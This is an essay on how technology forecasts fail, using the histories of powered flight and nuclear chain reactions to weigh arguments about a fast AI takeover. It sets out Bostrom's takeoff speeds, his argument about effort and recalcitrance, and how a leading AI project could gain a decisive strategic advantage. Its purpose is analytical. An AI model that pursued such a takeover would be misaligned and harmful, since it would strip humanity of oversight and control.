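# "Never" versus "not yet": timing errors in technology forecasts and the AI takeover debate

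## Whether, when and how fast: three questions in a technology forecast

A technology forecast is a claim about what people will be able to build, when they will have it, and how quickly it will then change things. People cite a handful of failed forecasts as evidence in the ongoing debate over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) that can improve its own design might become so capable, so quickly, that it takes control of the world before anybody can stop it.

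Many people consider an AI takeover magical thinking. In *Superintelligence*, a talk on his site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", but he argues with the idea at length because enough people believe it. On his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists five assumptions behind the expectation of a takeover, including that intelligence can expand without limit. He finds no evidence for any of them, so he classes the idea as religious belief.

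Defenders often answer that experts once called flight and nuclear energy impossible too. Critics often reply that many promised technologies, including AI, arrived decades late. In October 2017, for example, a user of the forum MetaFilter linked to an essay making the defenders' case, and about an hour later a reader objected that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive.

Both sides have real history behind them. They are often answering different questions with it.

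### One forecast, three claims

In an invented example, an agronomist predicts in 1980 that no machine will ever pick strawberries without bruising them. She adds that in any event no grower will be able to buy one before 1990, and that if one did appear, farms would need thirty years to replant in rows wide enough for it. A working machine goes on sale in 1995, and the replanting takes until 2025. She was wrong about whether the machine would arrive, but right about when it could arrive and how fast farms could adopt it. Her rival had predicted a machine by 1985 and also allowed thirty years for the replanting, so he was wrong only about the date. If he had predicted 1995 and expected growers to switch within two seasons, he would have been wrong only about the speed.

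The agronomist's "never" is an impossibility forecast, a claim that nobody can build the thing, either by a particular method or by any method. Her rival's prediction of 1985 is a timing error, a forecast that correctly says a technology will come but puts the date too early or too late. The thirty years of replanting illustrate transition speed, the time a technology takes to go from first working to having large effects. The wide rows are a complement, a second technology or condition that the machine needs to be of much use.

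Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, is a real case of the same kind. He was right that automatic computation was possible, but he was about a century early. According to the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke in ["The Failure of Imagination"], Babbage had the principles right but couldn't finish the machine because nobody could yet cut gears precisely enough. A dozen years after Babbage's death, a biographer wrote that the machine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. Clarke thinks it would have worked if the precision tools had existed, but only at the speed of cogs and shafts, and that automatic calculation could not reach its potential before electronics.

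### Clarke's two failures

Clarke also made the best-known attempt to classify failed forecasts, in two chapters of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), both headed "Hazards of Prophecy". The book began as a 1961 series of essays for Playboy, according to the foreword, which Arsov (2025) reproduces in *Quotes*.

A failure of nerve, in Clarke's sense, happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to "an inescapable conclusion". His examples come mostly from flight and rocketry. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton declared a shot at the Moon impossible because a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth and a gram of nitroglycerine holds fewer than 1,500. Clarke answers that the fuel does not have to escape. It can burn close to the ground and pass its energy to the payload, so a tenfold shortfall means only that each pound of payload needs at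 least ten pounds of propellant. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a round trip to the Moon would take a million tons at take-off for every pound carried. Clarke puts the figure at roughly one ton. Campbell calculated correctly but assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel fighting gravity.

In the second of the two chapters, Clarke describes the failure of imagination, which he finds less blameworthy. The forecaster handles the available facts correctly, but vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster will not admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but the spectroscope later made it possible to determine that composition from starlight. Clarke also includes the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic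 energy in this class.

The practical difference is large, because Campbell could have corrected himself by reading published work, including Robert Goddard's paper on rockets, which was already a classic, while nothing in print would have helped Comte.

Clarke also imagines telling a nineteenth-century scientist that two lumps of uranium 235, brought together suddenly, release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist replies, "That's magic, not science." The scientist would correctly say the same about a perpetual-motion machine, so the example doesn't show that people accused of magical thinking about AI are right, though it is easy to see why they would like it.

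Clarke did not carefully distinguish "never" from "not yet". His examples of "failures of nerve" include a forecast by Vannevar Bush, who ran the United States' wartime science effort and told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate intercontinental missile was "impossible for many years". Bush's claim was about timing, and since such missiles entered service about fourteen years later, it is unclear whether he was wrong. Clarke's own dates were unreliable too. Around 1970, he wrote in Caltech's magazine that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001.

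In the same piece, Clarke used "failure of imagination" more broadly than he had defined it. He applied it to a British post office engineer who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer had failed to foresee what telephones would do to business and social life. He did not deny that they worked, and his mistake did not depend on an undiscovered law of physics. People arguing about AI use the phrase even more loosely, to mean wrongly ruling something out because one cannot picture how anyone would do it. That meaning covers both of Clarke's original classes, so it blurs the distinction between missing a known fact and missing an unknown one.

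### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

In the AI debate, the question of how fast has its own vocabulary, most of it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives his three classes:

- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries;
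- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
- a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days.

Bostrom distinguished takeoff speeds by what people would have time to do. A takeoff lasting decades would allow for treaties, new institutions and repeated attempts. In one lasting months or years, governments could use the systems they already have but would hardly have time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, people could rely only on preparations they had already made. He also treated the length of a takeoff as separate from its date, so someone could consistently believe that takeoff is very far off and that it will take only a few hours once it begins.

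Other writers divide the scale differently. On LessWrong's *AI takeoff* page, a "hard takeoff" lasts from minutes to months, so a three-month transition is hard by that definition but moderate in Bostrom's scheme. In the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, a "fast" takeoff takes something like days or hours, while in a slow one the economy might grow by 10 to 30 percent a year before accelerating further. People living through that slow takeoff would still experience it as rapid change, since the world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year.

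Why would anyone expect days? Bostrom's argument starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, first because more investors and researchers join, and then because the AI does more of the work itself. The crossover is his term for the point where the AI starts contributing more of this effort than people do. If recalcitrance stays level or falls while effort rises, each improvement to the AI helps it make the next one faster.

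Grace set out the argument in ten steps and did not think it held. In her view, the most controversial step is that rapid progress before the crossover implies either explosive growth or a crossover soon. She illustrates the difficulty with Google. Suppose the company makes web search 10 percent faster, and its staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is a very weak feedback loop. The loop would be much stronger for an AI that did most of its developers' work, so a good deal depends on how much of that work it does.

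Speed matters to the takeover story because it affects how much power a lead gives. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page defines such an advantage as a superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination". The page adds that this depends on the surroundings, so a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which argues against a fast takeoff, explains that Bostrom's case relies on one because existing institutions and rival technologies would have no time to interfere if the whole transition took days or hours.

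A takeover does not strictly require a fast takeoff, however. Bostrom works through a case in which the transition takes a year and the leading project is six months ahead. Suppose that the first nine months are spent reaching the crossover and the last three on everything after it. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the follower, having started in month six, reaches the crossover only in month fifteen. The leader then has a vastly superior system while its nearest rival still relies mainly on human engineers. So evidence against a takeoff of days is not by itself evidence against a takeover, and no one can test a forecast of a "fast takeover" unless it specifies a duration.

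### The argument from precedent

An argument from precedent about AI uses the way past forecasts failed to judge how far to trust a present one. People made this kind of argument about other technologies well before AI. In 1935 P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, published a book on space travel and asked his readers to remember that flight, too, had once seemed impossible. The reviewer for *Nature*, whom Clarke identifies as the later Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley, replied that such an analogy "may be misleading", and that he thought this one was. Although he was badly wrong about rockets, he was right that the analogy could not settle the matter, since anyone with an impractical scheme can cite the same precedent.

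The best-known version about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to put off safety work until there was a clear sign that AGI was near. He argued that even for leading scientists, major developments very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up". His main examples are Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that flight was fifty years off, and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who doubted the nuclear chain reaction three years before he produced one.

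Yudkowsky thinks that when experts say a technology is "fifty years" away, they are mostly reporting that they do not see how to build it, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. The date of arrival depends on what the best-informed people in the field know, and most forecasters are not among them. He recalls asking a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

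He writes that "fifty years" does not mean two years, and that people who called flight decades away when it was decades away were correct. He concludes that hardly anybody can time such developments more than a year or two ahead. This counts against confident early dates as much as confident late ones, so the MetaFilter reader's complaint weakens the essay less than it seems to.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses much the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks to humanity's survival. He warns against assertions that a technology is impossible or too distant to worry about. He accepts that a confident denial from eminent scientists is a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but says it is not a reason "to bet our lives against it", because their track record is not good enough. Michael Aird quotes the passage in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020).

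Aird agrees with this conclusion and acknowledges that it is modest. It is a reason not to rely on expert denials, but it doesn't make what the experts deny probable or show when it would happen.

Aird objects that Ord and Yudkowsky rely on the same few cases, which they probably did not choose at random. Someone looking for spectacular misses could find four whether experts' forecasts were right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time, so the four cases give us almost no evidence about which rate is correct. They do show that confident experts can be wrong, which may be enough for Ord's purpose of deciding whether to take precautions.

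### Three things called speed

Ord introduces his warning by recalling "how quickly new technologies can be upon us". "Quickly" here describes an arrival that surprises people, not how long the technology then takes to change anything. The word has several other meanings in this debate.

The lag from first demonstration to wide use depends heavily on complements, such as roads for cars. Clarke recalls that when the first cars appeared, sceptics said that even reliable ones would be of limited use because there were no roads outside the cities. The obstacle was real, and removing it meant paving a good part of a continent. Outside pressure can shorten the lag. Clarke thought that without the war, atomic power might have taken most of a century to follow the discovery of fission.

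A discontinuity is a jump in measured performance above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If the best battery gains five miles of range a year and a new design adds a hundred miles at once, the jump is twenty years. The new battery may still stay in the laboratory for decades because it costs too much. A technology can also spread everywhere within a few years without any single model jumping above the trend.

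The length of an AI takeoff is a third quantity, the time a system takes to get from human-level ability to far beyond it, whether or not the system is widely used. A short takeoff need not involve a sudden jump, since steady compounding at a high enough rate would also be quick. Historians can date the spread of aircraft and measure jumps in the power of explosives, but they have no completed takeoff to time. The nearest parallels Bostrom can find are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. He puts the base rate for anything as large and as fast as a fast or moderate takeoff at zero, but still expects an explosive takeoff because of his views on effort and recalcitrance (how hard a system is to improve).

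## Heavier-than-air flight: declared impossible, then built

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Eight weeks earlier, one of the best-known scientists in America had argued in a magazine that inventors working with existing materials would fail. Ord calls the list of eminent scientists who got flight wrong "so well rehearsed as to be cliché", but the list is not reliable. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird looked up two of the unsourced quotations in the version that Yudkowsky links to and could confirm only one. The original texts are worth reading because the sceptics disagreed about exactly what was impossible.

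### What the sceptics wrote

In 1888, Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, made the most categorical denial, in *Popular Science Monthly*. He argued that no flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds, and that people could not hope to build flying machines as good as these animals. A machine with its engine, fuel and driver would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds. He therefore concluded that a true flying machine was physically impossible, a "never" that applied to every design.

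The astronomer Simon Newcomb was more careful. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he refused to answer the title question yes or no. He argued that a machine able to carry even one man needed "some new metal or some new force", so he ruled out flight only with the means then available. He also doubted that flight would be much use. He thought a flyer could carry only its owner, and that a Bostonian with wings would hardly reach New York more quickly or cheaply than by rail.

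Books of foolish predictions credit Newcomb with calling flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that its editor knows of no original source for the line. The page also has milder extracts from Newcomb's article of 22 October 1903 in *The Independent*. He thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird. He compared flight to squaring the circle, but added that past experience did not make it necessary to conclude that flight was impossible.

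He became firmer when he reprinted the essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), changing "quite likely" to "not impossible" and dropping the disclaimer about past experience. The book also contains the sentence that people now hold against him, in which he says that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces can make a practical long-distance flying machine, and that the demonstration is as complete as any in physics. By then the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing, but few people believed it. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the Wrights' reception, one reason was that scientists like Newcomb had already explained why it was impossible.

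The New York Times published the most quoted estimate of how long flight would take in October 1903, after a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac. The editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve flight, and a bird with none ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics might therefore manage it in one to ten million years, provided they could also overcome the relation between weight and strength in materials. The number is a joke, but read literally it means "not soon", and only if the materials problem can be solved. People who repeat the number usually drop that condition. *Sometimes, experts are very wrong* (2025), a blog post, omits it and reduces the scientists' reasoning to the observation that pigeons fly and ostriches don't.

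Newcomb expected readers to remind him that philosophers had declared things impossible that later came to pass. He replied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is poor reasoning about a wonder that people have long sought and never found. His example was an expedition to Texas, funded by Congress, to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. The scientists who called that absurd were right. Newcomb's general point was also sound, so his error must lie in what he believed about flying machines.

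### Which premise failed

Newcomb's main physical argument was that flight becomes harder as a machine gets larger. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold, because weight is proportional to volume, but increases its wing area only fourfold. Each doubling therefore halves the wing area available for each ounce of weight. Newcomb imagined a machine small enough for a watch-case that could fly around a room carrying a button, but he doubted that a scaled-up version of any size could carry a man.

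The geometry is correct, but the conclusion needs another premise, that a square foot of wing can hold up only a fixed weight. It can hold up more if it moves faster:

lift = constant × wing area × speed²

In level flight, lift equals weight. If weight grows as the cube of length and wing area as the square, the required speed grows as the square root of length, so a machine twice as long has to fly about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew this, because earlier in the same essay he wrote that a suitable speed would let a plane bear "any required weight", and that a plane ten feet square could carry a man at no more than a few hundred feet per second.

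The real difficulty is power. For machines of the same shape, drag is a fixed share of weight, and the power needed is drag multiplied by speed. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by 8 and the speed needed to stay aloft by about 1.4, so the power needed rises about 11 times, while Newcomb expected the enlarged engine to give less than 8 times as much. A designer who only enlarges a small machine will eventually run out of power, but a different structure or a lighter engine may prevent this, and the square-cube law does not determine how far such improvements can go.

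Alexander Graham Bell had raised much the same objection. He suggested building something equivalent to many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb accepted this as "quite true" and restricted his law to machines "on the same model throughout". After that, his case against flight rested on his estimate of what known materials and engines could do.

That estimate was wrong. In 1901 Newcomb had asked for a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. Such a metal would have to be slightly less dense than aluminium and far stiffer than any sheet that thin. The Wrights instead got stiffness from the structure, bracing two cloth-covered wings against each other with wooden struts and wire. Newcomb had also written of machines driven by steam or electricity, while the Wrights used a petrol engine, a type already used in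 cars.

In March 1904 the engineer and glider builder Octave Chanute sent Wilbur Wright an extract from a French rival's description of the Wrights' machine. The extract, in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, gives a weight of 338 kilograms, a wing surface of 47 square metres and an engine of 12 horsepower. The machine was about fifteen times as heavy as LeConte's limit and used no new metal or force.

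Newcomb also worried about landing. "How is he ever going to stop?" he asked of the pilot, in a passage from the 1903 article that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints. He thought a machine that lost speed would fall "a dead mass". But an aeroplane can glide without power, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. Newcomb's error was a failure of nerve in Clarke's terms, because the facts he needed were already in print.

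### One design and every design

In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern describes the general form of this mistake. A critic treats a technology as a chain of necessary steps, shows that one step will probably fail, and concludes that nobody will ever reach the goal. This is a fair criticism of one design, but inventors can try another or find a way to avoid the difficult step, so the goal is impossible only if every approach fails. In Gwern's example, a critic of the Wrights could have said correctly that their methods would never produce the flight of a bird, and would have been wrong only in adding that people could not fly. Balloons, propellers, jets, rockets and helicopters have all made flight possible without a bird's wing.

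For example, if ten designs each have an independent 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Someone who judged each design separately would predict ten failures and be right about nine of them on average, but the technology would probably still arrive.

That calculation depends heavily on the designs being independent. If all ten needed the same unavailable engine, they would fail together and the chance would be far below 65 percent. Gwern allows for this, accepting proofs from physical law that cover every design and conceding that some technologies have a single unavoidable bottleneck. Newcomb did attempt an argument from physical law, but it failed because his law applied only to enlarged copies of one machine. He had admitted this limit himself, then wrote as though the law covered every design.

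Gwern makes the same complaint about an argument that AI can never be dangerous. The argument is that many important problems are so hard in the worst case that no computer could solve them exactly at large sizes, so a machine could not be much more capable than a person. Gwern replies that the proofs are correct but concern worst cases, which a machine may rarely encounter or may solve well enough by approximation.

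None of this shows when a technology will arrive. People had tried many routes to flight for a century before 1903, and a forecaster who correctly counted the routes in 1850 would still have had to wait more than fifty years. Gwern recommends extending a technology's trend by twenty years and calls that period "a minor error of timing". Twenty years is minor if the question is whether the technology will arrive, but not for someone deciding what to prepare for this decade.

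### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Ord and Yudkowsky give more weight to Wilbur Wright than to Newcomb because Wilbur was best placed to know. The evidence for his "fifty years" remark is his 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he recalled making it to Orville in 1901.

Aird points out that this is Wilbur's own recollection of a private remark from seven years earlier. He might have made it up to improve the story, exaggerated it in memory, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. Even if he was sincere, a single remark to his brother is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish.

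Some commenters were not persuaded. One replied that Aird had confirmed the quotation and offered only speculation against it. Another doubted that the flaws were any worse than those in the average twentieth-century expert prediction, and warned that a critic can always find some reason not to count a forecast as serious. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small pool. If there have been only a hundred important technologies, and flight and nuclear weapons both surprised nearly everyone, then the rate of such surprises is at least 2 percent. Aird thought this was a good point.

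Wilbur's lecture to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, within weeks of the remark, helps to choose between Aird's explanations. In the lecture, reprinted by HackerNoon as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he said that people already knew how to build wings that would carry an engine and a pilot, and engines light enough to drive them. Only balance and steering remained, and once somebody had solved those, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

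His evidence included the 8,000-pound machine that Hiram Maxim had built in the 1890s, which lifted off its track and then crashed because nobody could steer it. Newcomb had also cited Maxim, but took Maxim's failure to continue as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable.

Wilbur may have meant the remark despite what he said in the lecture, since he could have thought that balance alone would take fifty years. But he had just come home from a disappointing season in which his glider produced much less lift than he had calculated, and frustration seems the most likely explanation. If so, his private remark in 1901 suggests that even the inventor could not foresee flight, whereas his public lecture that year suggests that a well-informed engineer could have known that most of the problem was solved, though not when somebody would solve the rest.

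### From first flight to mass travel

The longest flight of 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. Chanute's French correspondent called the result "not as grand as we thought", but accepted that it was new. Aviation then spread as follows:

| Year | Event | Years after 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | The Wrights' public demonstrations in France and Virginia | 5 |
| 1914 | First scheduled passenger service by aeroplane, across Tampa Bay in Florida | 11 |
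| 1919 | First non-stop flight across the Atlantic | 16 |
| 1939 | Regular passenger service by aeroplane across the Atlantic | 36 |
| Late 1950s | More people cross the Atlantic by air than by sea | about 55 |

The Wrights caused part of the first delay. They did not fly between late 1905 and the spring of 1908, while they looked for buyers and protected their design. Newcomb was still unimpressed in September 1908, when he published another article on flight. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, contrasts his view with the public's belief that aviation was making great progress.

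Three years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* set Harry Atwood's flight of more than a thousand miles against Newcomb's "demonstration". Newcomb had plainly been wrong about whether aircraft could fly, but his doubts about them as cheap, quick transport held up much longer. Atwood took twelve days, flying in stages, while a train took about one.

Armies adopted aircraft sooner than passengers did. Italian pilots dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and the countries fighting the First World War built well over 100,000 aircraft. For a state worried about its rivals, serious consequences therefore came closer to ten years after the first flight than fifty, though the war sped this up.

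AI Impacts, a research group that measures past technological progress to inform forecasts about AI, searched airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 for jumps equivalent to more than ten years of progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports only one. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at once. Average growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour each year. Because the records begin with the Wrights, they cannot show whether the brothers' first flight was itself a jump.

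Crossing the Atlantic looks different, because aircraft were competing with ships that had been making the trip for centuries. The 1919 flight averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts counts it as 351 years of progress in the speed at which a military load could cross the ocean. But it was a single trip by two men in a converted bomber, and paying passengers waited another twenty years for a regular service. That service required aircraft with more range and room, as well as better navigation and weather forecasts.

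## Nuclear chain reactions: from "moonshine" to the bomb in twelve years

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people who looked to the atom for power were talking moonshine. Less than twelve years later, on 16 July 1945, the United States exploded an atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. This is the strongest precedent for expecting AI to change the world suddenly, but how sudden it was depends on which starting date one chooses and what one measures.

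### What Rutherford ruled out

Rutherford was reviewing a quarter-century of work on transmutation, the changing of one element into another by firing particles at its nucleus. The newest tool was an accelerator that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built in his laboratory at Cambridge, whose beam of protons, the nuclei of hydrogen, had enough energy to split lithium atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal *Nature*'s account of the meeting, puts the warning about moonshine directly after a passage on such beams.

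Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts (the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles), while the proton that split it carried less than a million. But nearly every proton missed. If one in a hundred million hits, and each carries half a million electronvolts, the experimenter uses about three million times as much energy as the reactions release. Rutherford made this argument, according to the newspaper account summarised in the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, and he was right that accelerating the protons took far more energy than the broken nuclei released.

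Rutherford's view of other methods is less clear because the versions of his words differ. *Nature*'s reporter wrote that he called hopes of atomic power "the merest moonshine", without limiting the claim to any period or method. A 1939 biography, quoted in an editors' note to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), has him saying that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. Another version restricts the remark to "the means at present at our disposal". The first two versions are close to forecasts of impossibility, while the third correctly describes what was possible in 1933.

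If Rutherford did mean "never", his mistake resembled Newcomb's, since he applied a sound argument against one method to all methods. The method that worked used neutrons, which nuclei do not repel because neutrons have no electric charge, in a reaction that produces the neutrons it needs to continue. James Chadwick had announced the neutron in February 1932, and Rutherford predicted in his address that it would be a powerful research tool. But nobody in 1933 knew of such a reaction, which is why Clarke classed the forecast as a failure of imagination rather than nerve.

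Rutherford also may not have believed what he said. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as understanding the atom's store of energy better than anyone and fearing its release before people had learned to live in peace. In a footnote, Toby Ord mentions the possibility, explored by the historian John Jenkin, that Rutherford was hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. Ord thinks the lesson would still hold, because the public still could not trust the expert's confident statement. Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting*, answers that in that case the lesson would apply mainly where experts have a reason to play down a danger.

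### Szilard at the traffic light

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, read about the speech in London. By his own account, he was thinking about it on a walk and saw a way around the objection while crossing Southampton Row. If an element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a reaction without an accelerator.

Ord writes that this happened "the very next morning". Szilard dated it only to "about the time of" the meeting, and Ord acknowledges in a footnote that people dispute both the date and how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved. The first firm date is 12 March 1934, when Szilard began filing patent applications, so the idea came at most six months after the speech. Whether it took him one night or several weeks hardly matters to the case against Rutherford.

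More importantly, Szilard had solved only part of the problem. He had worked out what a chain reaction would require, including a critical mass, but he knew of no element that met the requirement. His favourite candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong.

Ord calls Rutherford's forecast partly self-defeating, because its confidence irritated Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed. Aird thinks this makes the error less surprising, since the discovery was not about to happen anyway. A commenter on Aird's essay drew the opposite conclusion, that expert forecasts are even less safe to rely on if confident denials prompt the discoveries they rule out.

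Both of them give the speech too much credit. Szilard had already read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, *The World Set Free*, in 1932, and had told a friend that year that if he wanted to save mankind he would probably go into nuclear physics. More importantly, he then spent five years without finding an element that would make the idea work. He wanted £2,000 to pay for tests of all 92 elements, which the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he might have better luck in Russia. Meanwhile, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it.

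Szilard had assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 21 December 1938 he wrote asking to withdraw it because he could not make the process work. That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had not been looking for a source of power, were finishing the paper that showed uranium breaking apart when it absorbed neutrons. The University of Chicago Magazine (1973) recounts that when Otto Frisch, who helped explain the result, told Niels Bohr about it, Bohr said they ought to have seen it before.

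Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter by telegram. He had been right that a chain reaction was possible and had thought about it longer than anyone, but he gave up on it in the same month that fission was discovered.

### Fermi's ten percent

Fermi had by then moved to Columbia University in New York. Early in 1939 Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that fission might release neutrons, which might lead to a chain reaction and to bombs. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. He said there was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him he put it at ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

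People now repeat the exchange in the debate about AI takeover, for instance in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the companion site to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The account comes from Szilard's memory, which his wife recorded on tape some twenty years later.

Aird doubts that Fermi made a mistake. Somebody who gives ten events a ten percent chance each should expect about one of them to happen, and the chain reaction may have been that one. To find out, we would need a fair sample of Fermi's other forecasts. A commenter replied that a listener who hears only "remote" cannot tell that it meant ten percent. If AI researchers privately thought there was a ten percent chance of AGI soon and told the public it was remote, their statements would be useless as a warning. The commenter also thought the exact figure was a distraction, because Fermi still considered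 failure more likely than success four years before he built the reactor.

This one outcome is only weak evidence against Fermi's judgement. A colleague who had said 50 percent would have given it five times the probability he did. His estimate was also soon out of date. In a single afternoon, on 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn put a source of slow neutrons, made from a block of beryllium and a rented gram of radium, beside some uranium and saw fast neutrons come out. Fermi, who had thought of the possibility independently and was already running his own experiment, confirmed the result by a different method.

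Fermi was unsure, gave a number when asked for one, and tested the possibility within weeks, so he is a poor example of an expert who confidently dismisses a technology just before it arrives. Rabi's answer is more useful, and it holds even if ten percent was exactly right. According to Szilard, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

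### Above one and below one

Neutrons were not enough on their own. Whether a chain reaction continues depends on a number that physicists call *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes:

fissions in generation *n* = fissions at the start × *k*ⁿ

Suppose a thousand atoms split at the start. If *k* is 0.98, only about 130 split in the hundredth generation. If *k* is 1.02, about 7,200 do. A 4 percent difference in *k* therefore decides whether the reaction dies out or grows until something stops it. If *k* is 2 and the reaction starts with a single atom, the number splitting passes a thousand after ten generations and a million after twenty, as Edward Teller, another of the physicists involved, explains in an interview for Web of Stories. After eighty doublings, the number is roughly that of the atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, eighty doublings take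 less than a millionth of a second.

This made forecasting very difficult before 1942. For natural uranium, *k* was the product of three quantities, each of which experimenters could measure only to within about 20 percent, so the combined error was about 35 percent. The best value anyone could hope for was around 1.1. An honest physicist could therefore get 0.9 or 1.1 from the same facts, and optimists tended to get the higher figure. In 1939 the Columbia group briefly believed that uranium in water would work, until a visitor, George Placzek, showed them why it would not.

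They turned to graphite, and their first large structure of graphite and uranium oxide gave a *k* of 0.87. They then removed the iron cans that held the uranium, because the iron absorbed neutrons, and obtained purer materials. According to Herbert Anderson, who worked on the project, the team in Chicago raised *k* above one on 2 December 1942. The reactor produced about half a watt that day.

Anyone who judged progress by energy output would have seen nothing at 0.87 and almost nothing at the moment of success. Anyone who knew *k* could see how far there was to go. The threshold was perfectly sharp, but crossing it did not in itself do anything dramatic. (Whether software that improves itself has a threshold of this kind is a separate question.)

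The Chicago reactor came four years after the discovery of fission, and the first bomb came thirty-one months after the reactor. Commercial power, which is what Rutherford had been talking about, took much longer. A reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951, and the first reactors to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954 and in Britain in 1956. Szilard had expected something like this. Soon after hearing of fission, he wrote in a letter that it might lead to atomic bombs, though he thought power from it would cost too much (quoted in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history).

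### Seven thousand years in one step

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the bomb with the method the group had used for aircraft. It compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. On that measure, Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was a jump of about 7,000 years of progress, one of the largest in the group's whole study.

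A rough calculation suggests that, at the earlier rate of progress, explosives would have taken about 7,000 years to go from the best chemical explosive of 1942 to Fat Man. A kilogram of gunpowder, which dates from around the year 800, is equivalent to about half a kilogram of TNT, and a kilogram of the best 1942 explosive to about 1.8. That is a 3.6-fold gain in some 1,140 years. Fat Man yielded the equivalent of about 4,500 kilograms of TNT per kilogram of bomb, or 2,500 times the chemical record. Matching that would take about six more 3.6-fold gains, each lasting 1,140 years.

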